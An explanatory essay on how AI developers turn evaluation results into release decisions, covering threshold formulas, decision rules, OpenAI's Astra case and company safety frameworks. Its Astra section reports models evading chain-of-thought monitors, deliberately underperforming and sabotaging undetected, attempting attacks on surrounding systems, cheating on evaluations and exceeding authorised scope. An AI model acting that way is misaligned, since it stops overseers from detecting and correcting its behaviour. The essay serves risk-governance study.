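|---|---|
| Below about 0.2% | Full release |
| About 0.2% to 7.5% | Restricted release |
| Above about 7.5% | Withhold |

At 1.9%, the developer should now restrict the model instead of withholding it, but this depends on how well the restrictions work. If they prevented only half the harm, restricted release would no longer be the best choice above 1.6%, and the developer would have to withhold the model.

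The formula is hard to use because C and L include things as different as lost revenue, delayed medical research and deaths. A developer also bears much of C when it withholds its model, while most victims of misuse would be outsiders. If the developer counted only a tenth of L, its limit would rise from 1% to about 9%. This is a strong reason not to let a company set the limit alone.

People may also disagree so strongly about the starting probability that they can't agree on p. Jeffrey describes the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule for this situation, which is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If a developer always withholds its models, its worst-case expected loss is C, which occurs when the model is safe. If it instead releases any model that passes three independent tests, the worst case is a dangerous model, which has a 0.7% chance of passing all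 three. The expected loss is then about 0.68C, so the tests are worth relying on. If 15% of dangerous models share a trick for passing all three, the worst-case expected loss rises to about 14.9C, and always withholding is better.

Minimax needs no starting probability, but it still needs C and L. Jeffrey considers it extremely pessimistic because it amounts to assuming the least favourable starting probabilities.

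### Five rules for turning results into a decision

Many simpler rules base the decision directly on test results, without first estimating the danger. Suppose a developer runs three independent tests, each of which catches 81% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The table assumes that 10% of models are dangerous and that L is 99 times C.

| When the developer withholds a model | Chance of withholding a safe model | Chance of releasing a dangerous one | Expected loss |
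|---|---|---|---|
| After at least one alarm | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.20C |
| After at least two alarms | 0.7% | 9.5% | 0.94C |
| Only if all three tests raise an alarm | 0.01% | 46.9% | 4.64C |
| Always | 100% | 0% | 0.90C |

**One alarming result suffices.** This rule does best in the table because releasing a dangerous model is so harmful. However, each added test makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests of this kind, a developer would withhold 64% of safe models, so it would have an incentive to run fewer tests or explain away the alarms. The rule works best when an alarm is a demonstration, such as a working attack, because demonstrations are rarely false alarms.

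**All tests must agree.** A developer that withholds only models that fail every test will rarely withhold a safe one, but here it would release almost half of the dangerous ones. It could also avoid withholding any model by adding a test that every model passes. The rule makes sense only when withholding a safe model is worse than releasing a dangerous one.

**The worst domain decides.** Under this rule, the developer assesses each domain, such as biology or hacking, separately and bases its decision on the worst result, so a good result in biology can't offset a bad one in hacking. But the rule can miss small risks that add up. A model with a 0.9% chance of being dangerous in each of five unrelated domains stays under a 1% limit in all of them, but has a 4.4% chance of being dangerous in at least one.

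A weighted total uses all the results and lets evaluators give better tests more weight. Requiring two alarms out of three is a simple version with equal weights, and in the table it does slightly worse than never releasing anything. In a total, low risk in some domains can also offset high risk in another. For example, a model with a 10% chance of danger in hacking and none in nine other domains would average 1%.

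**Experts judge the evidence as a whole.** Experts can notice problems that none of the other rules cover, such as two tests sharing a grader or a model probably having seen the questions in training. But their conclusion is hard to check or reproduce, and experts who work for the developer may have reasons to prefer one answer.

A developer could also combine these rules by pausing after a single alarm, asking experts to investigate it, and basing the release decision on the domain with the worst results. That seems better than using any one rule alone, provided that the developer can't switch to another rule when it dislikes the outcome.

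### How OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track capabilities that could cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model can reach a High or a Critical level. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

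OpenAI has acted before it was certain of a model's capabilities. In February 2026, it deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification it made as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical. While still assessing the model, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

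This can be reasonable under the threshold formula. Pausing some internal work costs much less than withholding a finished model, so a much smaller chance of danger justifies it. If a pause cost a fiftieth of C and prevented the same loss, the limit would fall from 1% to 0.02%.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.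 Astra's use of the unknown flaws is stronger evidence than its perfect score, because it can't have memorised them from public reports.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The dangerous capability was no longer in doubt, so the decision depended on whether the safeguards would work. OpenAI limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the tasks. Without its normal safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

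These are large improvements over Sol, but they don't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither announcement gives an estimated probability of severe harm or a refusal rate that would have led OpenAI to withhold the model. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected that the company's policy "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance.

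OpenAI reported in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better aligned than Sol and harder to misuse, but harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra can control this text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

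This makes some of the reassuring results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose, using invented rates, that both models misbehave in 2% of tasks, but monitors catch 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. Astra would then get half as many flags without behaving any better. This explanation would apply only if the flags depended on reading the models' reasoning. The test with opportunities to attack other systems is less open to this doubt, because an attempted attack is visible in what the model does.

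OpenAI points out that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when instructed to, and that the problem may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Both are good reasons not to conclude that the model hides things on its own initiative. Still, finding nothing with a monitor is weaker evidence if the model can evade it, and OpenAI wants better ways to check alignment than reading the chain of thought.

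Later in September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. One kind of bad result may have been enough to stop the release this time, but outsiders can't tell which rule the company applied.

### Two measures of automated research at Anthropic

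The choice of metric can matter as much as the decision rule. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, but its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a team does its tasks one after another, and AI cuts the time for 26% of the work to zero while the rest takes as long as before. The team then works 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the team's speed. These assumptions are crude, because AI may also speed up work that people lead, and the tasks it leads still take time. But a company that planned to restrict its models once they led a quarter of its research would already have acted, while one waiting for progress to double would not.

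### The European code and company frameworks

The European Commission's code leaves most of these choices to the companies that sign it. They must combine their evaluation results with other information when they estimate each risk, but they may express the estimate in numbers or words. The code doesn't prescribe a formula for combining conflicting results.

The code is stricter about accepting risk. Companies must describe and justify their criteria for an acceptable risk, normally defined as measurable levels of capability, and include a safety margin. They may go ahead only if they judge each risk and the overall risk to be acceptable. A company that finds a risk unacceptable must act, for example by restricting the model or not releasing it. But companies still judge the risks themselves, so the code works only if their criteria are clear enough for someone else to check.

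Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that such criteria were mostly unclear. They scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap with known solutions.

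The policies rarely contain the numbers needed for a decision rule. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but didn't say how likely such harm could be before the risk became unacceptable. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. None set a measurable standard for safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

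Many policies also let companies avoid acting. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a measure or would take it "as appropriate". OpenAI's leaders could decide without their safety advisory group, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the officer responsible for its policy made the final decision.

Several companies also tied their standards to what competitors do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase. A company can fairly argue that withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

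Stelling and colleagues studied only published documents, and a company with a vague policy may be careful in practice. Their scoring involved judgement, and their criteria came from a proposal that one of the reviewers, Siméon Campos, co-wrote. Companies have since revised their policies. The overall scores are therefore less informative than the specific omissions, which anyone can check in the documents.

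The Astra case shows how much can depend on details even when a commitment sounds firm. Stelling and colleagues say OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and continued smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It had put new security requirements in place by then, so it may well have kept its commitment. Outsiders can't easily tell, because they don't know exactly when the company had enough evidence to assign the level.

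### Discretion and rules fixed in advance

Fixing rules in advance makes it harder for developers to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing how much a delay would cost. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives this as one reason for setting explicit limits on risk. It adds that such limits help ensure that companies act on their risk estimates, and help align their conduct with society's concerns.

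Explicit rules also make it easier to see when a company weakens them. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments between two versions of its policy in 2025. Google DeepMind had changed "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" to "substantially accelerating" in one of its thresholds. Neither company clearly explained these changes. Anthropic, by contrast, published its reasons at length when it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. A published explanation lets critics respond to the company's reasoning, even though the commitment is still weaker.

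The case for discretion is that rules are only as good as the tests they rely on. If a developer had agreed to restrict any model with a time horizon above 20 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below the limit or far above it, depending on how evaluators counted its cheating. Fixed rules also tend to miss dangers that nobody expected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that companies can't simply borrow existing rules either, because most AI risk standards were written for systems with narrower uses.

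A numerical limit on risk can also distort the estimates. If a company may release a model at a 0.9% chance of danger but not at 1.1%, its staff have a strong incentive to justify the lower figure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges this problem and notes that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate. It therefore recommends that risk limits inform decisions but not determine them. Companies would use them mainly to help set limits on capabilities, which are easier to measure, and could rely on them more as risk estimates improve.

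Letting evaluation results inform a decision is sensible as long as companies don't ignore the inconvenient ones. Even without precise estimates, companies can state in advance how much risk they will accept, who decides, which results trigger a temporary pause and what evidence would be enough to dismiss an alarm. Experts would still interpret the evidence, and they should be free to act more cautiously than the rules require, for example when they find a danger that no test was designed to detect.

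Acting less cautiously than the rules require should be harder than acting more cautiously. The rules could require the developer to get approval from someone who does not profit from the release, and to publish its reasons. This would sometimes keep a useful model from people who need it, including those who defend computer systems against attack. That loss is usually acceptable if releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one. If the two mistakes are about equally bad, there is no case for making exceptions harder in one direction.
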